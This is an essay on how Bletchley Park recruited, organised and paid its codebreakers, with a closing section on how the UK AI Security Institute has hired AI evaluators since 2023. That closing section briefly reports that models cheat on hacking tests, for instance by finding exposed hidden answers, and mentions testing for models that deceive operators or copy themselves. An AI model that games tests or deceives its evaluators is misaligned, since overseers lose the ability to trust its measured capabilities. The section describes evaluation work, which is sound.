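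Wartime vetting was a weak alternative. It usually meant asking MI5 whether it had anything on file against a candidate, which didn't help if the person had been careful. Smith says the agency examined its mechanics and also vetted them heavily, although they would see little intelligence.

Even when MI5 did have something on file, it could fail to act. In 1943 the RAF posted an officer called Duncan Taylor to Bletchley. MI5 believed he was a communist sympathiser and had already asked the RAF about him, but the RAF thought him only slightly odd. His wife, Barbara Kuczynski, came from a family of German refugees who all seem to have been Soviet agents, according to Comer. MI5 learned of the posting from a tapped telephone call, and somebody marked the words "He is now in Bletchley" on the transcript. Nothing more happened. Comer thinks the MI5 officer probably didn't know what Bletchley Park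 was. If so, the agency had kept its secret so well that the people responsible for catching spies could not protect it. (There is no evidence that Taylor himself passed anything on.)

Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets, got past both kinds of check. His colleague Rudolf Peierls wanted him for the British bomb project, and Fuchs started work in May 1941. His clearance dragged on for months after that, as Coldspur shows from Peierls's own letters, although Peierls later recalled that full clearance had come before Fuchs started. Some MI5 officers were later horrified that ministries had let him go ahead, but wartime departments needed people too badly to wait. MK Heritage attributes to MI6 the view that "Anyone who was not pro-German was all right for us". That attitude was understandable in 1941, whether or not anybody at MI6 put it that way, but it would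 have let in any communist.

Denniston's first sixty or so high-grade recruits are too small a group for a count of spies to show whether recruitment by acquaintance was safer than recruitment through official channels. None of them is known to have been a traitor, while Cairncross and Taylor both seem to have arrived through official channels. But even if one recruit in a hundred had been a spy, a group of sixty would have contained none about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). There may also have been spies whom nobody caught.

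Vouching was probably better than a file check for judging whether a recruit was steady and could keep quiet, because the person vouching had watched the recruit for years. It was no better than the available vetting at detecting a hidden loyalty to Moscow, and both were bad at it. The agency could also have asked tutors at London and the women's colleges to vouch for people. It would have needed a few more trusted contacts, but there is no reason to think those recruits would have been a greater security risk than men from Cambridge.

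## How far does recruitment explain Bletchley Park's success?

Recruitment explains a good deal about how GC&CS first broke the German machine ciphers, but much less about how it came to read so many messages. A few recruits had ideas that the whole operation later depended on. Using those ideas took money, machines and thousands of other people, whom the cleverest recruits were often bad at managing. Other countries found able mathematicians by quite different methods, so recruiting over sherry and by private letter was probably not essential.

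### How successful was it?

The official history of British intelligence held that Bletchley Park shortened the war by two to four years. John Ferris, who wrote GCHQ's authorised history, says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* (2020) that "Bletchley is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is." He agrees that the codebreakers hastened victory, though perhaps by less than previously estimated. He points out that intelligence never wins a war on its own, and that Germany had the advantage in codebreaking early on because Britain protected its own messages badly.

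Ferris had wide access to GCHQ's secret files, so his doubts should be taken seriously. But nobody can measure how long the war would have lasted without Bletchley Park, and the answer would depend on fleets and armies as well as codebreakers. It is fairer to judge the agency's recruits by whether they regularly read messages the Germans thought were secure, soon enough for commanders to use them, and for much of the war they did.

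Ferris also warns about how people remember Bletchley. The National's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to Britain’s Second World War effort ‘overstated’* quotes him on a "cult of Bletchley" with "its saints and a martyr". Such stories are about individuals, and film-makers have understandably focused on Turing rather than the card index.

### The case for a few exceptional recruits

John Herivel, one of Welchman's former students, arrived in Hut 6 on 29 January 1940. By early February he understood how the Enigma machine worked and was worried that his colleagues were making no progress. According to Welchman, Herivel was sitting in his lodgings one evening when he imagined being a German operator about to send the first message of the day.

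The operator had to turn the ring on each wheel to that day's letter, put the wheels in the machine and then choose a starting position, which he sent unenciphered at the head of the message. Herivel guessed that a lazy operator would use whatever letters were already showing, which would be close to the ring settings. One message was not enough evidence, but if several operators began the day with similar letters, the ring settings were probably near them. If codebreakers could place each ring to within two letters either way, only 125 (5 × 5 × 5) of the 17,576 possible combinations would remain.

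For three months Herivel's idea was little use, because too few operators were lazy in the way it relied on. Then, in mid-May, the Germans stopped enciphering the message setting twice, and Hut 6 lost its only reliable method. Gwido Langer, the head of Poland's cipher bureau, kept a list of the keys that British and Polish codebreakers broke that year. Welchman used it to show that the breaks stopped for only five days. He credits Herivel's idea, together with another form of operator carelessness that Knox's section had already been studying. The official history credited the first bombes instead, but Welchman is probably right, because the only bombe at Bletchley by then was a prototype.

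Welchman asks who would have thought of Herivel's idea if the agency had not recruited him that January. Somebody else might have, given time, since Zygalski and Welchman had each come up with the perforated sheets independently. But time was short in the summer of 1940. Hut 6 was learning from each day's decrypts how the Germans phrased their messages, and it needed that knowledge to have cribs ready when the bombes arrived.

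Bill Tutte's breakthrough looks even harder to replace. Tutte had studied chemistry at Trinity College, Cambridge, before turning to mathematics, and his tutor, Patrick Duff, recommended him for war work. He joined the agency's research section in 1941. That August a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice on the same settings, with small changes of wording the second time. He was using the Lorenz, a teleprinter cipher machine that nobody at Bletchley had seen. John Tiltman compared the two versions and recovered both texts, along with the long string of characters that the machine had added to disguise them.

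A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off signals. Tutte took the first signal of every character in the string, wrote the sequence out by hand in rows, and looked for patterns that recurred from one row to the next. He found repeats at a distance of 574. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he tried rows of 41, and the patterns became much clearer. He inferred that the machine had a wheel with 41 positions. By early 1942 he and his colleagues had worked out all twelve wheels and so knew the machine's logical structure, though they did not see the machine itself until the end of the war.

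Turing chose his own problem. When he joined full-time in 1939, nobody at GC&CS was working on German naval Enigma, and he later said he took it up partly because "I could have it to myself". In a history that Smith quotes, Hugh Alexander recalled that only two people then thought anyone could break it: Birch because somebody had to break it, and Turing because breaking it would be so interesting. A sensible manager would have put Turing on something with better prospects. He still needed luck, since Hut 8 could not get far until the navy captured German cipher material in March 1941.

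A good idea was so valuable because one key decrypted every message the Germans sent with it for 24 hours. Even in the quiet autumn of 1939, the British were intercepting hundreds of Enigma messages a day. An expert's judgment could also save a great deal of labour. When the United States decided to build bombes in 1942, it planned an initial order of more than 300, but cut it to 96 after discussions with experienced British codebreakers, including Turing.

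Herivel, Tutte and Turing all reached Bletchley through people who knew them. Their success counts in favour of recruiting through personal contacts, but it doesn't show that this method was better than the alternatives. The agency found nearly all its early codebreakers this way, so almost any early breakthrough was bound to come from someone hired through a contact.

### The case for organisation

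Historians who study Bletchley Park as an organisation attribute its success mainly to how the work was organised, rather than to recruitment. Jon Agar, whom Smith quotes, calls the Bletchley of 1944 "an industrialized enterprise", with finely divided labour, a very large staff and machines at the bottlenecks. R. A. Ratcliff credits centralisation and what amounted to a production line for intelligence. Christopher Grey and Andrew Sturdy, who study management, agree that industrialisation mattered but find it less uniform than Agar suggests. In Grey's account, the agency combined the codebreakers' college habits with the factory methods of the machine rooms.

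The 1930s are good evidence for this view. GC&CS employed a few mathematicians by the early 1930s, but they did not lead it to build codebreaking machines. In May 1938, its naval section still assigned only one officer and one clerk to German traffic, neither of them a cryptanalyst. Smith concludes that hiring scientists was not enough to mechanise the agency, and that its leaders changed their methods only when a crisis forced them to. The people who then fought for the bombe inside the agency, Travis and Birch, were not scientists. Travis had come from the navy, and Birch was a historian.

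This argument shows that a few mathematicians were not enough, but not that the agency could have managed without Turing and Welchman. They arrived just as the war brought the traffic, the money and the sense of urgency. Travis and Birch could sponsor the machine only because Turing and Welchman had designed it.

However brilliant they were, the mathematicians could not have raised the money for the bombes without supporters in Whitehall. The agency got a budget of £100,000 to design the first bombe, and later machines cost about £7,500 each, compared with £9,000 for a Spitfire. Excluding its operators' pay, one bombe cost as much as employing 19 junior codebreakers on the top rate for a year. By July 1944 the agency had spent nearly £3 million with the British Tabulating Machine Company.

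Tony Comer guesses that at most 15% of the staff worked on intercepted material, and perhaps 2% on the finished reports. These small shares don't show that organisation mattered more than recruitment, because codebreaking and the work that supported it depended on each other. Suppose a day's key opens 300 messages, but the decoding room can type out only 100 of them before they are too old to matter. Doubling the number of codebreakers would add nothing, while hiring more typists could triple the output. But the typists can't produce anything until someone finds the key.

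Herivel's idea depended on other people in this way. To see a cluster of starting positions, he and his colleagues needed the first messages of many German operators early in the day. The intercept stations sent the opening details of every message to Hut 6 by teleprinter, page by page, and clerks there entered them on charts. A team under John Colman kept in touch with the stations by telephone round the clock. Welchman had planned most of this before the end of 1939. Without this system, Herivel would have had no quick way to use his theory about lazy operators.

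Few of the people who benefited from this arrangement knew it existed. Jean Howard, who had worked in Hut 3, interviewed many of her former colleagues in the 1980s and was astonished by how little they knew of the whole operation. Ralph Bennett, a duty officer in the same hut, publicly assumed that the intercept operators had found the right frequencies "by luck", which made Howard furious. Welchman, who tells this story, admits that he himself knew very little about how his best codebreakers did their work. Most veterans saw only one part of the operation, so their memories are a poor guide to who deserves the credit.

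Tutte's discovery needed even more support. Codebreakers who knew the structure of the Lorenz machine still had to find the settings the Germans had used for each message, and doing this by hand was too slow for regular use. The agency turned to Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office, whose team took 11 months to build Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers. It had more than 1,500 valves and read 5,000 characters a second from punched tape. The Post Office eventually built ten. Flowers was as exceptional as anyone at Bletchley, but the agency had borrowed him from another government department, not found him through a don's recommendation for the emergency list.

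### Where the college style failed

The early codebreakers were used to working as they pleased, and for the first two years much of the agency ran like a college. By late 1941 this was causing serious trouble. Huts 6 and 8 both needed the bombes, and although the first one had arrived in 1940, nobody set up a proper system for sharing them until 1942. Staff in Hut 3 were quarrelling with each other and with Whitehall. The hut had begun to send intelligence straight to commanders in the field, bypassing the service ministries' intelligence staffs, who resented it.

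The four codebreakers' letter to Churchill about staff shortages made the problem impossible to hide. They took care to say that Travis was not to blame, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. In February 1942, after an inquiry, the agency's overseers split it in two. Denniston went to London to run the diplomatic and commercial work, and Travis took over Bletchley Park and the military traffic. Keith Jeffery, the official historian of MI6, directly links Denniston's fall to the letter's complaints.

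It was a sad end for Denniston, who had found so many of the codebreakers. Bletchley Park judges that he led the diplomatic section very successfully for the rest of the war. He was probably better suited to a bureau of that size. The agency had asked him both to pick good people and to manage thousands of them, which are different skills.

Turing, whom Smith calls a poor manager, lost his managerial job too. Alexander transferred to Hut 8 in March 1941, partly to improve its administration, and gradually took over. He formally became its head when Turing left for the United States in November 1942. According to Bletchley Park, Turing supplied most of the theoretical ideas for breaking naval Enigma, but Alexander led the team to practical success. Alexander was also recruited through the old network, so personal contacts did sometimes find good managers.

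Eric Jones, who came to run Hut 3, left school at 15 to join the family business. He started his own textile agency in 1925 and joined air intelligence in 1940. In March 1942 the Air Ministry sent him, as a fairly junior squadron leader, to report on the trouble in Hut 3. Bletchley Park's *Group Captain Sir Eric Jones* notes that he had no relevant qualification except experience of industry. Travis accepted his advice and put him in charge in July.

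Calvocoressi, who worked under Jones, thought Jones did not look like the right man but emphatically was. Jones respected his clever subordinates without being intimidated by them, and he delegated freely. At its peak Hut 3 had about 545 staff, and in the last years of the war it handled at least 2,000 messages a day. Jones ran GCHQ from 1952 to 1960. He was as remarkable a find as any of the mathematicians, which makes it harder to separate talent from organisation. The agency needed talented organisers, but its university contacts were not looking for them.

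The bombes' output rose so fast mostly because the agency had more machines, rather than because of the reorganisation. Asa Briggs gives 16 bombes at the end of 1941, 49 at the end of 1942 and 99 at the end of 1943. Dividing each year's completed runs by the average of its opening and closing counts gives about 143 runs per machine in 1942 and 124 in 1943. The measure is crude, since sources disagree about the number of machines and four-wheel problems took longer, but it gives no sign that better management increased the runs per machine.

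Travis's new committee for sharing bombe time did at least end the worst of the quarrelling. Grey thinks it worked partly because several of its members had been friends since before the war. Denniston's preference for scholars over administrators had helped to create the muddle, but his way of recruiting also helped to clear it up.

The clever people remained hard to manage under Travis. After the war, Nigel de Grey observed that Huts 6 and 8, the two worst offenders in neglecting time stamps in 1943, employed the highest grade of staff. They had, he added sourly, "no doubt been taught to think for themselves". Managers could do little, because the only punishment stronger than a reprimand was dismissal, and they could hardly dismiss the staff of Hut 6. On Sigint Historian, Comer suggests that the codebreaking these people did on any given day probably outweighed whatever the agency lost.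 He is surely right, but he also regrets that the agency ignored people who knew how to make its paperwork move faster.

A dispute hampered work on the four-wheel bombe. When the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Enigma machines in 1942, two teams of engineers worked on faster bombes. C. E. Wynn-Williams, a physicist, designed an attachment for the existing bombes, and Harold Keen of British Tabulating designed a new machine. The agency first planned to build 34 of the attachments and only six of Keen's machines. Flowers then annoyed Wynn-Williams by redesigning part of his attachment, and the prototype failed.

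Welchman, by then in charge of machinery, tried to mediate but decided he lacked the engineering knowledge to say who was right. In May 1943 Flowers's team borrowed one of Keen's machines for tests, and it broke down so badly that the repair took a month. Welchman blamed the team for not oiling a gear wheel. They denied it, and Flowers told a meeting that Keen's design was thoroughly bad. Welchman wanted Flowers removed from the work altogether.

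De Grey heard both sides and compromised. The tests could continue, but only Keen's company could touch its machines. The agency got only 12 of Wynn-Williams's bombes. That August, Welchman called the arguments for using valves in the bombes "very weak indeed". He may have been right about the bombes, but Flowers was then building Colossus, which depended on valves and worked extremely well. If the agency had followed Welchman and got rid of Flowers, it could have lost its best electronic engineer. It needed somebody like de Grey, who had no stake in either design and enough authority to stop the quarrel.

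### Poland, the United States and Germany

Comparing Bletchley Park with other countries' codebreaking agencies can roughly separate the effects of talent, hiring method and organisation. The comparison is only rough because each agency had different resources and a different enemy.

| Country | Where it found codebreakers | How it organised them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | A course for mathematics students at Poznań, from 1929 | One small bureau |
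| United States | Civil service examinations, correspondence courses, women's colleges | Separate army and navy agencies |
| Germany | Universities and the armed forces | Several rival bureaus |
| Britain | Mostly personal contacts at first | One central agency |

The best evidence that individual talent mattered comes from Poland. Its cipher bureau learned of Germany's interest in Enigma by chance, when a German firm aroused suspicion by making a fuss about a parcel at Warsaw customs. The bureau opened the parcel over a weekend, found a cipher machine and packed it up again. It then organised a cryptology course at Poznań for mathematics students who were fluent in German. Three of them, Rejewski, Różycki and Zygalski, became permanent staff in Warsaw on 1 September 1932. The bureau soon put Rejewski in a room by himself to work on Enigma.

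German operators were already enciphering each message setting twice, and in 1932 they all used the same starting position for the day. The first and fourth letters of each message therefore stood for the same letter. If one message had D first and V fourth, and another had V first and P fourth, Rejewski could link D to V and V to P, and carry on until he came back to D. About 60 messages gave him a complete set of these loops. He worked out how the loops related to the machine and eventually derived six equations for three unknown sets of wiring.

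Rejewski was wondering whether anyone could solve them when, on 9 December, his superiors gave him documents that French intelligence had bought from a German traitor, including two months of settings. He still made no progress until he guessed that the Germans had wired the keyboard to the wheels in alphabetical order. The alphabet can be arranged in about 4 × 10^26 ways, so he could hardly have tried them all. By January 1933, after little more than four months on Enigma, he had made it possible for the Poles to read current German messages.

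Knox, the classicist who led the British attack, came close before the war but failed to make the same guess. This doesn't show that mathematicians were better at such guesses, because Rejewski made his by asking himself what a German would do, as Herivel did. Rejewski's mathematics, with help from the stolen documents, had brought him to the point where one good guess was enough.

Poland also shows where talent stopped being enough. In December 1938 the Germans increased the choice of wheels from three to five, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from six (3 × 2 × 1) to 60 (5 × 4 × 3). The Poles now needed ten times as many perforated sheets. The last key they broke before the war was for 6 July 1939, and they didn't break it until 26 August. In July they told the British everything they knew, and GC&CS had the sheets made.

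Welchman believes that in January 1940 Turing took a set of Zygalski sheets to the three Poles, who had escaped to France. They broke a key straight away. Of the 126 keys on Langer's list, they later broke 21 and Bletchley broke 105. This episode shows the value of ordinary work more clearly than any other, because the same three men had been stuck until others supplied the labour to make the sheets, which were Zygalski's own idea.

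The official history estimated that, without Polish help, the first bombe would have arrived in January 1941 instead of May 1940. Welchman calls this "utter nonsense", because he thinks the British would probably have kept believing that they could not break Enigma without a capture. If he is right, Poland's early decision to train mathematicians explains part of Bletchley's success as well as Poland's.

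The United States found first-rate codebreakers without relying on friends. In 1930 William Friedman, the army's chief cryptologist, hired three young mathematicians, Frank Rowlett, Abraham Sinkov and Solomon Kullback, who had done well in civil service examinations. Within a year the navy was asking this small army team for help with Japanese traffic, according to *Cryptologic Challenge*, a history of cooperation between the two services. In 1940 a team under Rowlett broke the main Japanese diplomatic cipher machine without seeing one. That feat compares well with anything done at Bletchley, and Rowlett had been recruited through the sort of examination that GC&CS had found almost useless for finding codebreakers.

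From 1941 the US Navy also asked women's colleges to pick out promising final-year students, who took a secret correspondence course in codebreaking and posted their answers to Washington. Those who passed could join when they graduated. The colleges still chose whom to invite, so this was not an open competition, but the navy saw how each student handled real cipher problems before it hired her. It could do this without revealing current secrets because the basic methods of solving ciphers were old. GC&CS taught its dons similar material before the war but did not use it to test large numbers of strangers.

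American industry could supply bombes much faster than Britain could. The National Cash Register Company had prototypes by May 1943 and was building two machines a week that autumn, whereas British Tabulating had delivered about six in its first 15 months. But the Americans were short of intercept stations and of experience with Enigma, so money and factories alone would not have got them far against it.

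Germany had many good mathematicians and hired some of them as codebreakers. It spread them among separate bureaus for the Foreign Office, the armed forces' high command, the army, the navy and the air force. Hermann Göring also had a large interception service of his own. These bureaus competed for staff and often kept their results to themselves. No German agency combined interception, codebreaking and intelligence for all the services on a scale close to Bletchley's.

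Germany had the talent but lacked a central agency. This is weaker evidence for the importance of organisation than it seems, because the two sides were attacking different ciphers. German codebreakers never regularly read Typex, Britain's main cipher machine, and a single German agency might have failed as well. Even a divided effort could do great damage against weaker systems. The German navy's codebreakers read much of the Allies' convoy traffic until June 1943, when the Admiralty finally replaced the code.

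## How were the recruits paid, and did they stay after the war?

GC&CS offered its senior civilian recruits about £600 a year, which was good pay for a young academic, but service officers often earned more for the same work. Managers argued about the difference for most of the war and never settled it. After the war, most of the famous codebreakers left, and the agency planned to keep only about one post in nine. Those who stayed could have a permanent career, starting in shabby offices on the edge of London.

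### What the jobs paid

In August 1942 the agency wanted three people to translate Italian decrypts. It offered them the grade of Temporary Senior Assistant at £600 a year, which Smith calls generous. The table compares this with other wartime pay. The Wrens' rates come from a scale that Smith found in the agency's files. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence, written "d".)

| Post | Date | Pay |
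| --- | --- | --- |
| Wren | Early 1942 | 1s 8d a day, or about £30 a year |
| Leading Wren | Early 1942 | 3s 3d a day, or about £59 a year |
| Junior codebreaker on the top rate | During the war | About £400 a year |
| Temporary Senior Assistant | August 1942 | £600 a year |
| Administrative officer, Press and Censorship Bureau | November 1939 | £625 to £1,100 a year |

A Senior Assistant therefore earned about 20 times as much as a new Wren, although the navy also fed, housed and clothed the Wren. A salary of £600 was not exceptional by Whitehall standards. The press bureau's two administrative officers, whose pay appears in Hansard (1939), started on more than that.

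The agency's pay was a big improvement for a young don. Turing's fellowship at King's was temporary and worth about £300 a year plus rooms and meals. *Must have been alluring*, from Alan Turing's Manchester, quotes letters from May 1939 between two senior fellows, the historian John Clapham and the economist John Maynard Keynes, about his future. Keynes thought it would be "absolutely disgraceful" to drop Turing after six years and wanted to find him a small payment on top of the fellowship. Clapham would consider extending the fellowship to nine years, but would not pay him from the college's teaching fund, except perhaps for a year while a colleague was away. Both men called Turing brilliant, but neither could promise him a permanent job. The agency was lucky that its main competitor for mathematicians had so little money to offer them.

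Well-paid desk jobs for young men were politically awkward. On 26 September 1939 an MP asked how many non-combatant posts paying £500 or more the government had created since the declaration of war, and how many had gone to men aged 18 to 41. The Treasury minister replied that the information was not available (Hansard, 1939). Turing, 27, and Welchman, 33, were both in that age range and had been at Bletchley Park for three weeks.

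### Different pay for the same work

The armed services generally paid better than the civil service, so two men doing identical work could earn very different amounts. Regular officers also had a grievance, because they had spent years earning their rank while the agency's temporary officers went straight into fairly senior ranks on the same pay. The pay gap was especially wide for soldiers below officer rank who worked as cryptanalysts and translators.

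The agency was discussing its cryptographers' pay by August 1941. In October 1942 one of its assistant directors, probably Nigel de Grey, wrote to Stewart Menzies that service officers were better rewarded than others for the same work. The National Archives lists the letter in the same file as Travis's appeal for more officers, the Air Section's request that the Air Ministry promote some of the section's RAF officers, and the Treasury's reply to another promotion request from the section. A section head who wanted to reward two good people might therefore have had to persuade two departments.

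Managers had three ways round the problem. They could promote soldiers extremely fast, as when Asa Briggs went from private to regimental sergeant major. They could put a civilian into uniform with a rank that had little to do with soldiering. Or they could move a civilian to a better-paid grade. Joan Clarke, for example, was graded as a linguist, though she knew no languages.

These fixes helped individuals but tended to create new complaints. When a civilian became an officer overnight, the regulars had another reason to complain, and the civilians he left behind were no better off. Regrading helped civilians only one at a time. A lasting solution would have needed a single rate of pay for each job, regardless of employer. The services were unlikely to cut their officers' pay to suit the agency, and if the Treasury had raised civilian pay at Bletchley, civil servants elsewhere would have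 wanted the same.

The agency could not set a single rate because other departments paid most of its staff. The accounts were also confused, partly on purpose. In 1941 the Post Office lent technicians whose salaries came to £18,429, and the government hid the sum in an appendix to the Post Office's accounts under "free services rendered". The Foreign Office's published figure for the agency's salaries in 1939 was £348,878. That would be more than £1,700 each for the 200 or so people who were there when war broke out, which cannot be right. For 1941–42 the published salary figure was £620,281, while the figure in the Foreign Office's private accounts was £207,569.

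Managers tried to make the differences less obvious. Early in the war, the agency encouraged officers to wear civilian clothes to work because it thought uniforms would cause friction between people doing the same job. But soldiers in the ranks still had to wear theirs. When somebody proposed a cafeteria for all ranks in 1942, this looked like a new source of resentment, and a memorandum that June recommended that all service staff wear uniform at all times.

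With pay like this, the agency would normally have lost people to better offers, but wartime controls mostly kept them from leaving.

### Planning for peace

In the last months of 1945, J. I. C. Crombie and A. J. D. Winnifrith exchanged letters about how big the peacetime agency should be and what it should pay. Crombie ran finance and staffing at the Foreign Office and earned £1,700 a year. Winnifrith's job at the Treasury, on a pay scale of £1,150 to £1,500, was to control the cost of the civil service. Michael Herman, who joined GCHQ in 1952, describes the exchange in *Recruitment in 1945 and ‘Peculiar Personal Characteristics’* (Schaefer, 2024).

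| | Posts in 1939 | Posts requested for peacetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer grade | 35 | 260 |
| Subordinates | 133 | 750 |
| Total | 168 | 1,010 |

The agency requested six times as many posts as in 1939, but only 11% of the official wartime maximum, which Herman gives as 8,902. It also wanted senior people to make up 26% of the total, compared with 21% before the war. It could do without most of the bombe operators once the German traffic had stopped, but it still needed people who could attack an unfamiliar cipher.

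Britain was close to bankruptcy, and both officials were conventional high-fliers who had entered through the annual academic competitions. Herman writes that it "could not be more wrong" to expect, as a historian might, that they would halve everything. He adds in *GCHQ Directors* (Schaefer, 2024) that Whitehall officials tried hard to get the recruitment strategy right.

Their goodwill most likely came from the value the agency had proved during the war to the departments that would have to pay for it. Its senior staff also cost little compared with its machines. At the wartime rate of £600, all 260 officers would have cost £156,000 a year, about the price of 21 bombes.

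The 1945 arrangements created two classes of senior staff, because the agency needed people with a flair for the work as well as people who could manage it. The A class was for future leaders and the B class for specialists, while a separate C class did the executive and clerical work. Under Denniston, the agency had hired scholars and expected some of them to run large sections, with mixed results. Specialists could now be promoted without becoming administrators.

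### Who left and who stayed

Of the four men who wrote to Churchill in 1941, only Hugh Alexander made his career in codebreaking. He joined the peacetime agency and became head of its cryptanalysis. Milner-Barry went to the Treasury. Welchman went to work for the department store John Lewis and later emigrated to the United States. Turing designed a computer at the National Physical Laboratory, then returned to King's in 1947 for the last year of his fellowship. He soon left for Manchester, where Max Newman had become professor of mathematics.

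Clarke and Margaret Rock stayed in codebreaking, as did Eric Jones, the head of Hut 3. Dennis Babbage, the chief cryptanalyst in Hut 6, went back to Magdalene College, Cambridge, as a tutor.

Many of those who left had never meant to change careers. They had joined the agency temporarily and had their own subjects to return to. The agency would have had trouble matching what Manchester offered Turing and Newman, who could work on computers there and publish under their own names. Clarke, who stayed, had come to Bletchley at 22, before she had an academic post to go back to. Alexander chose the agency even though he had another career open to him, so whether people stayed was partly a matter of taste.

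The agency still got some benefit from the people who returned to universities. NSA's *Tests of Crypt Ability* (1954), a memo by an American liaison officer, mentions that wartime staff who now taught at British universities could look out for promising students. Adcock and Birch had done the same for Denniston after Room 40 closed.

### Life at Eastcote

GCHQ moved out of Bletchley Park over four days, starting on 1 April 1946. Sigint Historian's *GCHQ* (2023) explains that the site was too big for the reduced staff, and that people who had joined before the war could reasonably expect their jobs to return to London. The new headquarters was at Eastcote, a former bombe station in the north-western suburbs, far from the agency's pre-war offices by St James's Park. The departments that used its intelligence felt as distant as before.

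Tony Comer's *Records and Memory* (Sigint Historian, 2025) describes postwar conditions. The staff worked in the same sort of temporary wartime buildings they had just left. Much of London's bomb damage remained unrepaired, heating was limited, and food rationing was stricter than it had been during the war. The government rationed potatoes, which it had never done in wartime. Salaries were low and income tax was 45%.

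The one clear improvement was shorter hours. The working week had fallen from 56 hours in wartime to 42.5, compared with 45 in the rest of the civil service. But by December 1949 management had announced that the week would rise to 45.5 hours the next year, with work on Saturday mornings.

American codebreakers heard about this from their liaison staff in London and sent Christmas parcels in 1947, 1948 and 1949. The 1948 shipment included a thousand half-pound packets of tea and a thousand one-pound packets of sugar. GCHQ raffled the parcels among clerical staff only, on the grounds that the others could afford the black market. The clerks soon realized they would do better to pool their tickets and share the winnings.

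GCHQ's Director reported in 1949 that about a thousand staff on the lower salary scales had shared the parcels over the three years. Comer takes this to mean nearly everyone in a clerical job. Some of them had probably left by then, but the figure gives no reason to think that Crombie and Winnifrith had cut the request for 750 subordinates sharply.

### Keeping people

Denniston had been able to borrow lecturers for the war with a tactful letter and a salary for the duration, but to keep good people afterwards, GCHQ had to compete with other employers by offering promotion and a pension. By 1954 it had moved to Cheltenham and set out its terms in a printed circular. A man entering the A class at Cheltenham started on about £515 a year if he had done two years' National Service. Women, and men who had not served, started on about £458. According to the circular, recruits could expect promotion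 at about 30 to the next grade, which paid men £1,150 to £1,570 in London. Staff got 36 days' leave a year and a pension to which they did not have to contribute.

The circular set separate pay scales for men and women in the A class. In London, both started at £470 in the lowest A grade, but men could rise to £855 and women only to £750. Above that grade, women's pay was lower at every point.

Recruitment had become more formal too. In the summer of 1954 between fifty and sixty graduates applied for the B class, and GCHQ invited fifteen for interviews and tests. It appointed four, along with two people who already worked there in other grades. The tests included transposition ciphers and a translation from an invented language called Ish. According to the American memo, the results served mainly as a check, and the university's recommendation and the interview counted for more. The Civil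 Service Commission, which had once been little help in finding codebreakers, now reviewed every appointment GCHQ proposed.

Gwen Tovey's memoir on Sigint Historian shows why the B class was useful. She worked on Soviet teleprinter links until April 1946, then went to Oxford and returned to Eastcote in 1949. GCHQ first gave her a middling executive post, which paid more than anything the university's careers officer had suggested. Two months later a selection board put her on the fast track to the A class, but this cut her pay considerably. After three months she spent a month's salary on a suit and asked to leave the fast track. She later passed the board for the B class and stayed in it for the rest of her career.

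Tovey's first job back was dull because most of the links now carried only a little practice traffic, though GCHQ kept somebody watching them. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, the links suddenly became busy, and Tovey was the only person who understood how they worked. She had moved to another section years before but was still at GCHQ, so her managers could call her back to read the logs. They then had her devise a week's course to teach others how to do it.

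## How have governments recruited AI evaluators since 2023?

In 2023 the British government decided it needed people who could test advanced AI systems, but it had almost none. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI policy, employed one researcher with experience of the most capable systems. Three years later the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded to do the testing, had about 200 staff. AISI got permission to appoint some specialists without the usual open competition, nearly doubled some civil service salaries with an allowance, and opened technical jobs to people of almost any nationality. The United States offers evaluators comparable salaries, but its testing centre has about an eighth of AISI's budget and lost two directors between April and July 2026.

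### What evaluators do

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four things evaluators would test: whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, how it affected people and society, how easily an attacker could defeat its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself without help. AISI would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release it.

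The daily work is easiest to see in the AI Security Institute's cyber team. The tasks in its standing advert, *Expression of Interest*, include building tests, running them on companies' unreleased models and checking strange behaviour. Some tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, where the model must break into a system and find hidden text. Others use a cyber range, a mock computer network where the model can attempt a whole attack. An evaluator has to build the range, give the model suitable tools, run it many times and read the records to find out what it did.

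Testing gets harder as the models improve. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert that closed in August 2026, the best models can work independently for days. One attempt at a test can take just as long, and one attempt is rarely enough. If a model completes an attack one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model could not do it. Thirty attempts would cut that risk to about 4%.

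Models also cheat. For instance, a model might find the hidden text in a file that the tester left exposed, which would make it look like a better hacker than it is. AISI's advert says that evaluators investigate cheating, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses AISI's American counterpart, has published research on it. Evaluators might also underestimate what a system can do, as DSIT warned in 2023.

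Some problems appear only after release. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, said in an interview in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that testing tends to lag behind use.

Job adverts from the AI Security Institute (AISI) give a fair idea of which skills are scarce. For one technical job in September 2026, AISI favoured people who had attacked systems to find their weaknesses (red teaming) and had written a lot of production-quality code. Its *Chief Research Officer* advert required a significant body of original work on frontier AI. Even the programme manager had to understand the research well enough to challenge it. Plenty of people can write good software, and many know computer security, but far fewer can also design an experiment on a model that may be cheating.

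### The first hires

DSIT's only researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, paused his PhD to join in April 2023 after Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, recruited him. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined in June as chair of a new taskforce, which became AISI that autumn. Hogarth's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) describes eleven weeks of hurried hiring.

Hogarth and Rajkumar did some of the recruiting in person. Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that one potential recruit told them in July 2023 that they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Irving was joining as a research director.

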